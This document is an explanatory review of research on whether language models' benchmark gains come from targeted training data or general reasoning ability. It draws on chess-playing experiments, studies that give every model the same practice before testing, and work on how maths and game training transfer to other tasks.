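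Choosing a good move is harder in unfamiliar positions even for an engine. The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself and never saw human games. Its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets, a factor of about 14. For GPT-5 at minimal effort, the factor was about 16. Because these ratios are so close, they can't measure reliance on human game records. Random positions may also be unfamiliar to Leela, since its practice games presumably began from normal positions, so this comparison doesn't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity either.

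The familiar positions, in contrast, come from the first few moves of the game, when it is hard to do much damage. Even random legal moves lost only about 100 centipawns there, while GPT-5's legal moves at minimal effort lost 26.

In unfamiliar positions, the legal moves chosen by all three GPT models without reasoning were no better on average than random legal moves. This comparison may be unfair to the models, because the researchers averaged each model's loss over only the positions where it found a legal move, but the random player's loss over the whole set. That set includes positions in check with very few legal moves, and when only one move is legal, the random player's loss is zero.

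The board format could also have made the models seem less skilled than they are. Models probably learned most of their chess from lists of moves, but the researchers gave them these positions in FEN. GPT-3.5 made an illegal move in 63% of standard opening positions, although ChatGPT-3.5 could play legally for about 30 moves when given a suitable prompt and a move list. At least for that model, the low score in familiar positions must be partly due to the format.

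Unusual positions might make FEN even harder for models to read, because their strings may break into less familiar sequences of tokens than those of common positions. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that a model with robust general ability should cope with an unusual string. That is a reasonable standard, but misreading the board is a different problem from not having learned how a knight moves.

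Kolasani and colleagues compared board formats in LLM Chess and found that the effect on play depends on the model. When they gave positions in FEN, a one-line text notation, instead of as a board drawn with chess symbols, o4-mini's score against an opponent that plays random moves rose from 73% to 95%, while Grok 3 Mini's hardly changed.

Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their positions either. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for checks on boards that showed the pieces as letters instead of the usual symbols, and both groups erred less than 1% of the time. That experiment changed how the pieces looked, not how familiar the positions were, so it supports the researchers' view of human players only indirectly.

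### What changed when GPT-5 could reason

Most of the runs allowed almost no reasoning, a severe restriction on a task that requires checking every attack on the king. The researchers limited Claude's replies to 1,024 tokens, for example, and it reached the limit in 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions. In all 200, Claude had started reasoning in ordinary text instead of giving its move in the required format. Nearly all of these replies ended without a legal move and were counted as illegal. Excluding the cut-off replies lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%. The positions it didn't finish may have been harder than the rest, so 54.3% isn't an estimate of how it would have done with more space.

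The researchers also ran the full test on GPT-5 at moderate effort. It made no illegal moves in the familiar and near-familiar sets, and its illegal-move rate in the unfamiliar set fell from 65% to 12%. Nearly all the remaining illegal moves came in positions where its king was in check. In the other unfamiliar positions, the rate was 0.9%, or about two out of 230. This suggests that GPT-5 can apply the rules even on random boards when it has time to reason, although it still missed some checks.

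The quality of its moves improved too, but not as much. Its legal moves in unfamiliar positions lost 186 centipawns on average, down from 537. Losing an average of almost two pawns per move is still poor chess, and far worse than the 9 centipawns it lost in familiar positions.

Even so, Pleiss and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. One of their reasons is that the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions widened. The average loss was about 16 times higher in unfamiliar positions at minimal effort, and about 25 times higher at moderate effort. In absolute terms, however, reasoning helped more in unfamiliar positions, where it reduced the loss by about 550 centipawns, compared with about 40 in familiar positions, where there was little room to improve.

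The ratio is a poor guide here because it divides by a very small number. The figure of 25 comes from the moves that GPT-5 gave in standard notation, with a loss of 11.7 in familiar positions and 299 in unfamiliar ones. For the moves given as start and target squares, which the researchers graded with a shallower engine search, the losses are 9.3 and 287. The ratio rises to 31, which would suggest worse play, even though both losses are lower, so it can't support much of a conclusion.

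Their other reason is that reasoning brought less improvement per token in unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position, and its loss fell by 22.5% for every 1,000 tokens. In unfamiliar positions it used about 17,000 tokens, and its loss fell by 3.8% for every 1,000. But harder problems usually take more work, whether or not someone has seen similar ones before, so the result is compatible with inefficient general reasoning as well as with reliance on memory.

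The researchers are more careful when they discuss their limitations. They say they observed an association between familiarity and performance but can't isolate its cause, because changing how familiar a position is also changes its pieces, its pawn structure and how tactical it is. They also define memorisation as good performance on familiar positions and generalisation as good performance on unfamiliar ones, so any drop on unfamiliar positions counts as weak generalisation, even when part of it comes from a missed check or a cut-off reply.

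### Reasoning models against a random opponent

LLM Chess provides some evidence that reasoning helps a model play in positions that don't appear in recorded games. In its first stage, each model plays 30 games as Black against an opponent that moves at random. Random moves soon lead to positions that two sensible players would never reach, similar to the near-familiar positions in the previous study.

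Kolasani and colleagues found that 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of these games on average, while 29 other models won 0.7%. These averages leave out 35 models that failed to complete any game. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at medium effort.

Much of this difference comes from how well the models follow instructions rather than how well they play chess. Errors in using the commands for viewing the board and moving ended 72% of games played by models without reasoning and 24% of those played by reasoning models. The random player checkmated the models without reasoning in only 2.8% of games. When o4-mini only had to name a move, its score at low effort rose from 73% to 97%.

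Some models had no trouble with the commands but still rarely won. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o completed all 30 games, winning one, losing two and drawing 27. It mostly failed to checkmate its opponent, even though the opponent had no plan. Not knowing the rules doesn't explain this, because the model could always ask for a list of legal moves.

The benchmark gives models a list of legal moves, which also limits how well it can test whether they follow the rules on their own. When the researchers removed the list and gave the board in FEN, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63% to 37%, but o4-mini's only from 95% to 87%. At least one reasoning model could therefore work out legal moves well enough to beat a random player without the list.

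Playing against a real engine, o3 at low effort earned a rating of about 758, which is above the chess.com average of 611, but it scored only 3% against an engine level rated about 1375. Kolasani and colleagues contrast this with mathematics and programming competitions, where the same type of model beats most human participants. If one general reasoning ability determined performance in all three, the model's chess should not be so much weaker. The newer ratings suggest that the gap has narrowed, but they don't show why.

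The researchers also checked whether models that are better at chess are better at programming. The correlation between the models' chess ratings and their scores on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, was 0.686, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The p-value was 0.089, which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Together, the two figures imply a sample of only seven, and at least five of the seven must be o3-mini or o4-mini at different effort settings, because only two other models were eligible. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect that a model does better on both tests when it reasons for longer.

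Comparing a model with itself at different settings is more informative, because its training stays the same. Against the weakest level of the chess engine, o3-mini scored 11% at low reasoning effort and 68% at high. Extra training data can't directly explain that gain, which came from elicitation, as did GPT-5's improvement in unfamiliar positions.

Training can still affect how much a model gains from thinking longer. Chess would be easy to include in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since a program can check whether a move is legal and an engine can grade its quality. A model trained this way might have learned to look for checks and calculate a few moves ahead, and it would then use its reasoning time better in chess than in other games. No public evidence shows whether o3, GPT-5 or the newer reasoning models were trained this way. Their results in unfamiliar positions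 count against simple recall of game records, but don't show whether the models can reason well in general or have learned to reason about chess in particular.

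## What happens when researchers add the training data themselves?

Added data alone can produce large gains on a task, even in models far too small to hold a conversation. Researchers who train their own models can show this more directly than people studying OpenAI's releases, because they know what data each model received. They can change the data while keeping the model the same, give several models the same data, and check whether a test position appeared in training. Few outsiders could afford to repeat these experiments on a model as large as GPT-4, so most of the evidence comes from much smaller models.

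### Models that learn only chess

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million games from Lichess. Each model started with random parameters and learned to predict the next character in a game record. Neither was given the rules, a picture of the board or any English text.

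The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo. An earlier model of the same size had reached about 1300 Elo after a day of training on 5 million games. Karvonen had the training data and could easily check whether the model was repeating games from it. In a sample of 100 games, all had diverged from the training games by the tenth turn.

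The smaller model was trained on the same games the same number of times but won only 46% of the games it played. Ignoring draws, that puts it about 130 Elo below the larger one. So a larger model can get more out of identical data, as OpenAI's puzzle results suggested. The choice of training games also mattered, as models trained on Stockfish's games played 100 to 200 Elo better than those trained on human games, although the test may have favoured them because their opponent was also Stockfish.

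### KinGPT and the mate puzzles

A model can also do very well on a chess test without being trained on whole games. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a 25-million-parameter model called KinGPT only on chess positions paired with their best moves. The test had 300 puzzles, with 600 positions in all, in which the player must force checkmate in one, two or three moves.

Tang made three versions of KinGPT and compared them with ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model. ChessGPT started as RedPajama, a general model, and was trained further on chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites.

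| Model | Parameters | Chess training | Right move | Legal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 25 million | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT-Chimera | 25 million | the same, plus Beaver's positions | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 25 million | 54,681 game positions | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | games, puzzles and chess text | 27.9% | 83.7% |
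| RedPajama | 3 billion | none added | 1.2% | 19.3% |

The last two rows show the same model before and after its developers added chess data. Its score rose from almost nothing to 28%, the closest example here to a capability spike with a known cause.

KinGPT did much better than ChessGPT with less than a hundredth of the parameters. Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's training data, so it wasn't repeating stored answers. But the training and test puzzles came from the same Lichess database, and every one has a winning move to find, so the training data was very closely targeted at the test.

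Tang's results show that a model can score well on chess puzzles by practising puzzles alone, so a good score doesn't require any wider ability. They don't establish Tang's broader conclusion that the high scores of chess-trained language models come largely from pattern-matching. KinGPT's success doesn't show how ChessGPT arrived at its lower score, since the two models may solve puzzles in different ways. Tang also tested KinGPT only on puzzles, so its ability to play a whole game is unknown.

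Beaver's poor result doesn't show that practice on game positions is useless for solving puzzles, because Woodpecker had 244 times as many positions. Beaver also went over each of its positions about 12 times as often, which would encourage memorisation. To separate the effects of the kind and amount of data, someone would have to train a model on either 54,681 puzzle positions or 13 million game positions. Tang acknowledges that Beaver's failure doesn't directly count against models that learned from far more game positions. Karvonen's models made almost no illegal moves after 16 million games, which also suggests that Beaver had too little data, though those models worked from lists of moves and not from single positions.

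Changing the harness can produce a similar-looking gain. Tang gave RedPajama up to ten attempts at each position, with a chess engine that rejected wrong moves and listed the legal ones. RedPajama's score rose from 1.2% to 21.2% with no extra training, not far below ChessGPT's. But a program picking ten different moves at random from a list of 30 would find the only winning move a third of the time, so most of the gain came from the engine's help.

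### Reinforcement learning on chess

KinGPT and Karvonen's models learned chess from scratch, but commercial developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a model already pretrained on general text. Two groups have tried this approach with chess, and both found that it works up to a point.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each model received the board and a list of legal moves, reasoned in writing, then chose a move. It tried each position several times, and training made attempts like those that earned more reward than the others more likely.

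The researchers compared two kinds of reward for training models to play chess. The first gave one point for the best move and nothing for any other. Two of the three models failed to learn this way, probably because when every attempt at a position was wrong, all of them earned zero and training had no better attempt to reinforce. The second reward came from a separate chess network that estimated the chance of winning after each move, so a decent move earned more than a terrible one. This reward generally worked better, and it also worked better than training the models to copy the best moves.

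All the models still levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles, while chess programs rated about 1800 solve 66.5%. Hwang and colleagues first suspected that the models didn't know how to reason about chess, so they trained two of them on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before applying the rewards. The two models then wrote much fuller analyses but reached a similar limit, and one did worse than before.

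The researchers then tested the original models' chess knowledge. They gave each model a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position. Every model scored 0%. In a second test, the models chose the better of two moves, and the versions that could follow instructions scored between 52% and 54%, barely better than guessing. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned too little chess in pretraining and that reinforcement learning couldn't make up for this. They think reinforcement learning works well in mathematics because pretraining data contains so much of the subject.

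This explanation is reasonable, but the tests don't prove it. The 0% comes from an all-or-nothing test, so a model with partial knowledge could still score zero. The reinforcement learning also used relatively few positions. KinGPT was trained on about 700 times as many, and the network that supplied the rewards was trained on 15 billion. Hwang and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would take two copies of the same base model, continue pretraining one of them on chess, and give both the same reinforcement learning.

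In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) came closer by teaching a model about chess before rewarding it for good moves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on discussions of chess rules and tactics, then on examples of reasoning that led to good moves in games between language models. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning, using Stockfish to grade the moves.

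| Measure | Qwen3-8B | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, legal moves listed | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 | 1524 |
| Chose one of the top three moves, legal moves listed | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% | 14.8% |
| Chose one of the top three moves, no list | 2.1% | 13.3% | 20.2% | – |
| Made a legal move, no list | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% | – |
| Named the piece on a given square | 36.0% | 70.5% | 79.0% | – |

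Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, is rated about 1600 on Lichess but 2220 on ChessArena's scale. The final model's rating is also uncertain because the model played only 16 rated games, so the results for single moves, which come from 1,000 positions, are better evidence.

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in finding legal moves and reading the board. Reinforcement learning then nearly doubled how often the model chose a top move from a list, and it also helped the model find legal moves without a list. But it hardly improved the model's ability to name all the legal moves of a particular piece, where the share of correct answers rose from 51.9% to 52.6%.

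Even the final model solved only 10.5% of puzzles, compared with 74.6% for Maia-1100. Liu and colleagues note that its poor play without a list of legal moves may mean that it still relies on memorisation, and they suggest more pretraining on chess as a possible remedy. Both groups suspect that their models saw too little chess in pretraining, but neither added more and measured the result. If they are right, a jump that appears after reinforcement learning may be due in large part to data that the developer added earlier.

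### Giving every model the same practice

The chess experiments add data to one model at a time. Researchers can also test whether data explains the difference between existing models by giving all of them the same data before testing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

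The researchers call the practice they wanted to correct for "training on the test task". It includes adding targeted data and any other use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as choosing a mixture of text because it raises benchmark scores. It doesn't require training on the test's own questions, and the researchers don't regard it as cheating. They compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers similarly propose preparing every model for the tests.

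The method has four steps.

1. Estimate the computation that went into pretraining each model, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.
2. Test all the models and measure how much better the newer ones score than older ones with the same computation. The researchers drew the line at November 2023, because around then developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer material to pretraining.
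3. Fine-tune every model on the same large set of relevant examples. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths problems with solutions.
4. Test the models again and repeat the measurement.

For the second and fourth steps, they fitted the equation

score = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · new

to the results. Here r is the score from guessing and C is the computation. Below the threshold c, models only guess, and above it their scores rise at the rate α. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. The number of interest is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same computation.

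Before the extra training, θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards, it was close to zero on both and no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the training, and some rose from chance level to well above it. The newer models gained little, presumably because they had already been trained on similar data.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tested whether they could create the same advantage themselves. They took only older models, fine-tuned one copy of each on data for the task, and left another copy unchanged. The fine-tuned copies outscored the unchanged ones by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups on this data, the difference disappeared again.

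The researchers also found evidence against contamination as the main cause. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it. The newer models did clearly better when the same questions came with a list of options marked A to D. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the options, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more.

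Practice also changed the scale at which abilities seemed to emerge. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about the scale of Pythia 410M, which took roughly a seventeenth of the computation to train. The threshold still appeared under a smoother scoring rule of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended, so at least part of this apparent jump depended on the training data and not on the metric.

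#### How much of the progress disappeared

After the adjustment, the best score for a given amount of computation had improved about one-sixth as much since November 2023. This figure covers only part of AI progress because it leaves out gains from using more computation. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, before today's reasoning models.

The findings are also less clear on harder tests. The advantage vanished on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MuSR, a reasoning test. But it shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest MATH problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their practice material didn't match these tests well enough. For example, most of their practice questions had four options, while MMLU Pro questions have ten. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options reduced the remaining advantage from 2.4 points to 1.6,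 which was no longer significant. That supports their explanation but doesn't rule out some real improvement on hard problems.

Even on GSM8K, "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small advantage. In a related analysis, the estimated advantage after the added training was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with a true advantage of five or six points, still far less than the 19 points before that training.

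The largest difficulty is working out what models learn from the added data. A model trained on 600,000 maths problems may learn the format of the test, but it may also learn some maths. If older models catch up after this training, the result shows that targeted data was enough to produce the newer models' advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage was fake. Similarly, a school that raises its exam results through extra lessons has taught its pupils something, though perhaps only what is on the exam.

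#### Later experiments

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects web documents for their similarity to benchmark training examples. In experiments with more than 500 models, training on the selected documents worked as well as training on a widely used filtered dataset with up to 2.1 times the computation, and it improved scores on nine of ten tasks. A developer could therefore get the benefit of doubling its computation without adding test questions or writing new material. The gains weren't entirely specific to the targeted benchmarks. When the researchers selected documents to match a varied set of other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ones.

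*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) makes the equalising method easier to use on the many tests that have no suitable practice material. It trains each model on one example from the benchmark and then applies reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. Two related maths tests, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the models quite differently before this training and much more similarly afterwards. That agreement is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the shared ranking is right. Because the models practise on the questions that later determine their scores, the method measures how well they perform after practice, not when they first meet a task.

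### Can narrow data produce understanding?

Karvonen's chess models suggest that a model can understand a task even when the task was in its training data. To make legal moves late in a game, a model has to work out where the pieces are from the moves so far, and there is good evidence that these models learned to do so.

The evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read one fact from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The chess model represents its input as 512 numbers at each layer. For each of the 64 squares, Karvonen trained a probe to take weighted sums of those numbers and classify the square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one might work out the board by itself.

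On games that neither the model nor the probes had seen, the best probes got 99.6% of squares right. Probes on a model with random parameters got about 75%, since many squares are empty or easy to guess. The difference shows that training had put information about the board into the model's activations. The 99.6% is the accuracy per square. If errors on different squares were independent, the probes would get all 64 right in about 77% of positions (0.996⁶⁴).

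Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. A bishop's position might be readable from the activations but have no effect on the next move. Karvonen tested this by editing the activations when the model was about to move a piece. The edit removed that piece from the model's internal board but left the written record of the game unchanged. If the model relied on its internal board, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece.

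After the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board. Without the edit, only 41% were, mostly because the model tried to move the missing piece. So the internal board influences the model's choice of move, although the edits were imperfect and sometimes blurred the positions of other pieces.

This skill is real but fragile. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate against the weakest Stockfish fell from 70% to 17%. Stockfish at level 2, by contrast, won 81% of its games against level 0 with or without random openings. The model's drop seems to be partly because it predicted weak moves to match an opening that resembled weak play. Karvonen computed the average difference between the model's activations in games by strong and weak players, then added it while the model played. The model's win rate after random openings rose to 43%, with no new training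 data.

The remaining gap may arise because the model plays worse in unfamiliar positions or because the edit is crude. An accurate internal board also doesn't imply that the model plans ahead, since it could track where the pieces are and still choose moves from familiar patterns. Any understanding it has is limited to chess, because it can read and write only the 32 characters of chess notation.

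## Does training on one task improve performance on others?

Training a model on one task often improves its performance on others, mostly similar ones, but sometimes makes it worse at less similar tasks. Karvonen's models play only chess, so the evidence for this comes from general models. Researchers train these on one kind of task, then test them on kinds they left out of the training.

A jump in performance on one task can come from added training data and also reflect general ability if there is transfer, meaning that training on one task improves performance on others. Suppose a developer added chess games to a model's training data, and the model became better at both chess and planning delivery routes. The jump in chess would then come from the added data and also reflect general ability. If the model became better only at chess, the jump would be evidence only about its chess ability.

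If training data targeted at one task improved every other task as much as that one, all the scores would rise together and no single score would spike. So when targeted data causes a spike, much of the benefit has stayed with the targeted task, though other tasks may have gained something.

Near transfer is improvement on a task that closely resembles the training task, such as Olmo's gain on GSM8K after training on imitation MATH problems. Far transfer is improvement on a task that seems to have little in common with the training task, such as better algebra after training on poker. There is no sharp line between the two, and transfer can look farther than it is, for example when a model trained on math improves on science questions that require algebra.

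### Training on mathematics alone

Whether training on maths improves a model's performance on other tasks depends heavily on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on the same maths problems in different ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy only those solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that had right answers. With reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on whether the model's final answer was right.

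| Test | Base model | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
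| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and copying solutions produced similar jumps on these two maths tests. The model also improved on all eight tests outside maths after reinforcement learning, but got worse on six of them after copying solutions. Two developers could therefore train on the same maths problems, report almost the same gain in maths, and end up with models that perform very differently on other tasks.

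Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that in most of those that did well in maths, the gains had not carried over to other areas. The gains generally carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning. The published models differ in data, size and design, so the experiment on a single base model is stronger evidence.

The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers and changes it only slightly, while copying pulls it towards another model's way of writing. Some of their measurements support this. The model's next-token probabilities shifted less after reinforcement learning than after copying. On maths problems, the words reinforcement learning affected were often logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while copying affected many words unrelated to the problem.

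Their measurements of the model's internal activations fit the explanation less well. On the last four tests in the table, the activations moved by 36.9 units after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after copying, yet performance improved after reinforcement learning and got much worse after copying. Another model, trained to copy solutions without extended reasoning, moved by 113.7 units but lost less performance than the one that moved by 38.2. Training the model to copy its own correct solutions could show whether the teacher's writing was the problem.

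The average amount of transfer in this experiment also depends on a few tests. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each test, they calculate the relative gain,

relative gain = (new score − base score) / base score,

then divide the average relative gain outside maths by the average relative gain in maths and multiply by 100. After reinforcement learning, the index for the four other reasoning tests (GPQA to HeadQA in the table) was 79.6. Most of that comes from ACPBench, where the score rose to six times its starting value. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of only about 15.

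The index can also mislead because it divides by a model's improvement in maths, so a small improvement inflates it. This is the main reason it was highest, at 741.5, for the model that copied solutions without extended reasoning. The individual scores are a better guide. After reinforcement learning, they rose solidly in science and programming, where multi-step reasoning helps, but barely in following instructions, from 69.2 to 70.0.

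### Training on games

Games are a harder test of far transfer because they are very different from exam questions. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker), and a simple negotiation game. Each model played against itself, wrote out its reasoning before every move, and received a reward only at the end of the game. Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each, about 51,000 samples in total, and included no maths problems.

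The researchers then gave the models six maths tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Average before | After imitating games | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
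| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's average score to 43.4, which was most of the improvement it got from training on all three games. Self-play also led to a higher average score than imitation for every model, which agrees with the maths experiment.

Liu, Yu and colleagues think the games taught habits of reasoning that also work in maths. They had GPT-4.1 look for three such habits in 290 game transcripts and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the models went through a problem case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because few maths problems call for it. This overlap doesn't show that the models learned the habits from the games, since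 going through cases is also a standard way to solve maths problems.

A failed version of the training gives better evidence that written reasoning mattered. The researchers normally subtract the average result for that game and side from each reward, so the model gets no credit for the advantage of moving first. When they left out this step, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the step included, the written reasoning stayed long and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

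The researchers also tested near transfer between games, using models that had each practised only one. In Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games against the other two specialists. It looks like skill with probabilities carried over from poker. But against Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three specialists won at least 97.6% of their Pig Dice games, so the poker specialist's advantage nearly disappeared. The untrained base model won 0.2%. Such a large difference in such a simple game suggests that the base model had trouble playing at all, perhaps because it didn't give its moves in the required format.

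An ordinary instruction-tuned model played almost as well as the model trained on all three games. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, its average win rate across six games was 57.6%, compared with 59.5% for the game-trained model and 18.7% for the base model. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require practice at games.

### Which kinds of practice help with which tasks?

Training on one task can improve performance on a second much more than training on the second improves the first. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers four domains, including maths, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases. The researchers trained a specialist model in each domain and evaluated it on the other three. Nine of the 12 combinations were better than the base model. General reasoning benefited from training in every other domain,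 while SQL was the most isolated domain, and the worst combination was training on SQL and testing on maths. These results are mathematical guarantees about performance, not ordinary test scores, so they are better evidence of which domains help each other than of how much they help.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also reports that domains differ greatly in how much practice in one helps with the rest. It proposes a method for choosing training tasks on this basis. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters in a particular direction, and the method compares these directions across domains to estimate whether a step that helps one will help the others. A developer using this method would favour tasks that help in many domains. The model could then improve on many tasks even if the developer had targeted only a few, and an outsider who saw only the list of training tasks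 would underestimate its improvement.

### Did the training add ability or bring it out?

In both the maths and the game experiments, part of the apparent transfer probably came from drawing out abilities the model already had. A base model may ramble, skip its working or fail to state an answer that a program can grade. Almost any training that rewards clear reasoning and a definite answer could fix these problems and so raise scores on many unrelated tests.

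Of the gains, the one on ACPBench is the most likely to come from learning the answer format. The score rose from 10.7 to between 65 and 70 after each of the three kinds of maths training, even though their effects on other benchmarks differed widely. Maths problems seem unlikely to teach a model so much about planning, but they could more easily teach it to give its answer in the expected form. Format may also explain some of the losses. The model trained to copy maths solutions fell to 2.3 on HaluEval, probably because it stopped answering in the expected form, and it may still have the underlying ability.

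The game experiment supports the same conclusion. The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two models that had already been through post-training gained 2.0 and 1.4. High starting scores can't explain this difference, since the Llama model started at an average of only 23.9. The two post-trained models had probably already learned to reason in writing and finish with an answer, so there was less ability left for the games to bring out. The comparison is imperfect because the five models also differ in their pretraining.

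The comparison may also overstate the benefit of training on two of the eight tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave the Qwen base models worked examples in the prompt for these tests, but don't report doing the same for the trained versions. If the prompts differed, the gains reflect both the change in the model and the change in how the researchers tested it.

Another possibility is that the base models had already been trained on the test questions, as in the experiments with spurious rewards that Ettinger and colleagues cite. The researchers in the maths and game experiments didn't build the base models themselves, so they couldn't rule this out. The smaller Qwen model's results on the 2025 AIME suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. That exam took place less than three months before Qwen3 came out, which left little time for its questions to enter the training data.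 The model's score on it still rose from 6.2 to 13.3 after training on games, about the same proportion as on the 2024 exam.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether the reward had to depend on good play, and it did. When the model played an opponent that moved at random, it often won whether or not it reasoned well. Training collapsed, and the test scores didn't improve. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model learned until it found winning strategies, then levelled off, and it gained less on the reasoning tests than with self-play.

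Training on tasks other than maths can also improve a model's maths. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varies the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with a second model grading the replies, improved maths and programming almost as much as reinforcement learning on maths problems with checked answers. Training with checked answers brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever the prompts. The experiments used short training runs and models that answered without extended thinking, so the results may not apply to the long reasoning runs behind today's leading models.

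If chat practice improves maths nearly as much as maths practice, then most of the maths ability in those experiments must have come from pretraining. This weakens both the case that games or maths problems teach general reasoning and the inference that a jump in maths after reinforcement learning must come from maths problems. Commercial releases have all been through post-training, so a new round of narrow practice between releases should improve very different tasks less than experiments on base models suggest.

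### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks weak transfer is the most basic fault of current models. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His argument starts from the puzzle that models do very well on difficult tests, yet can fix one bug in a program by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

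Sutskever's main explanation depends on both how developers choose training tasks and how little the models learn beyond them. Pretraining used so much text that nobody had to think hard about what to include, and adding more text made a model better at nearly everything. Reinforcement learning requires developers to choose tasks, and he suspects that many base their choices on the tests they want a new model to do well on. This would do little harm if the models generalised well, but they don't, so their test scores rise much faster than their usefulness.

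Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The second practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second will have the better career. Sutskever says that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

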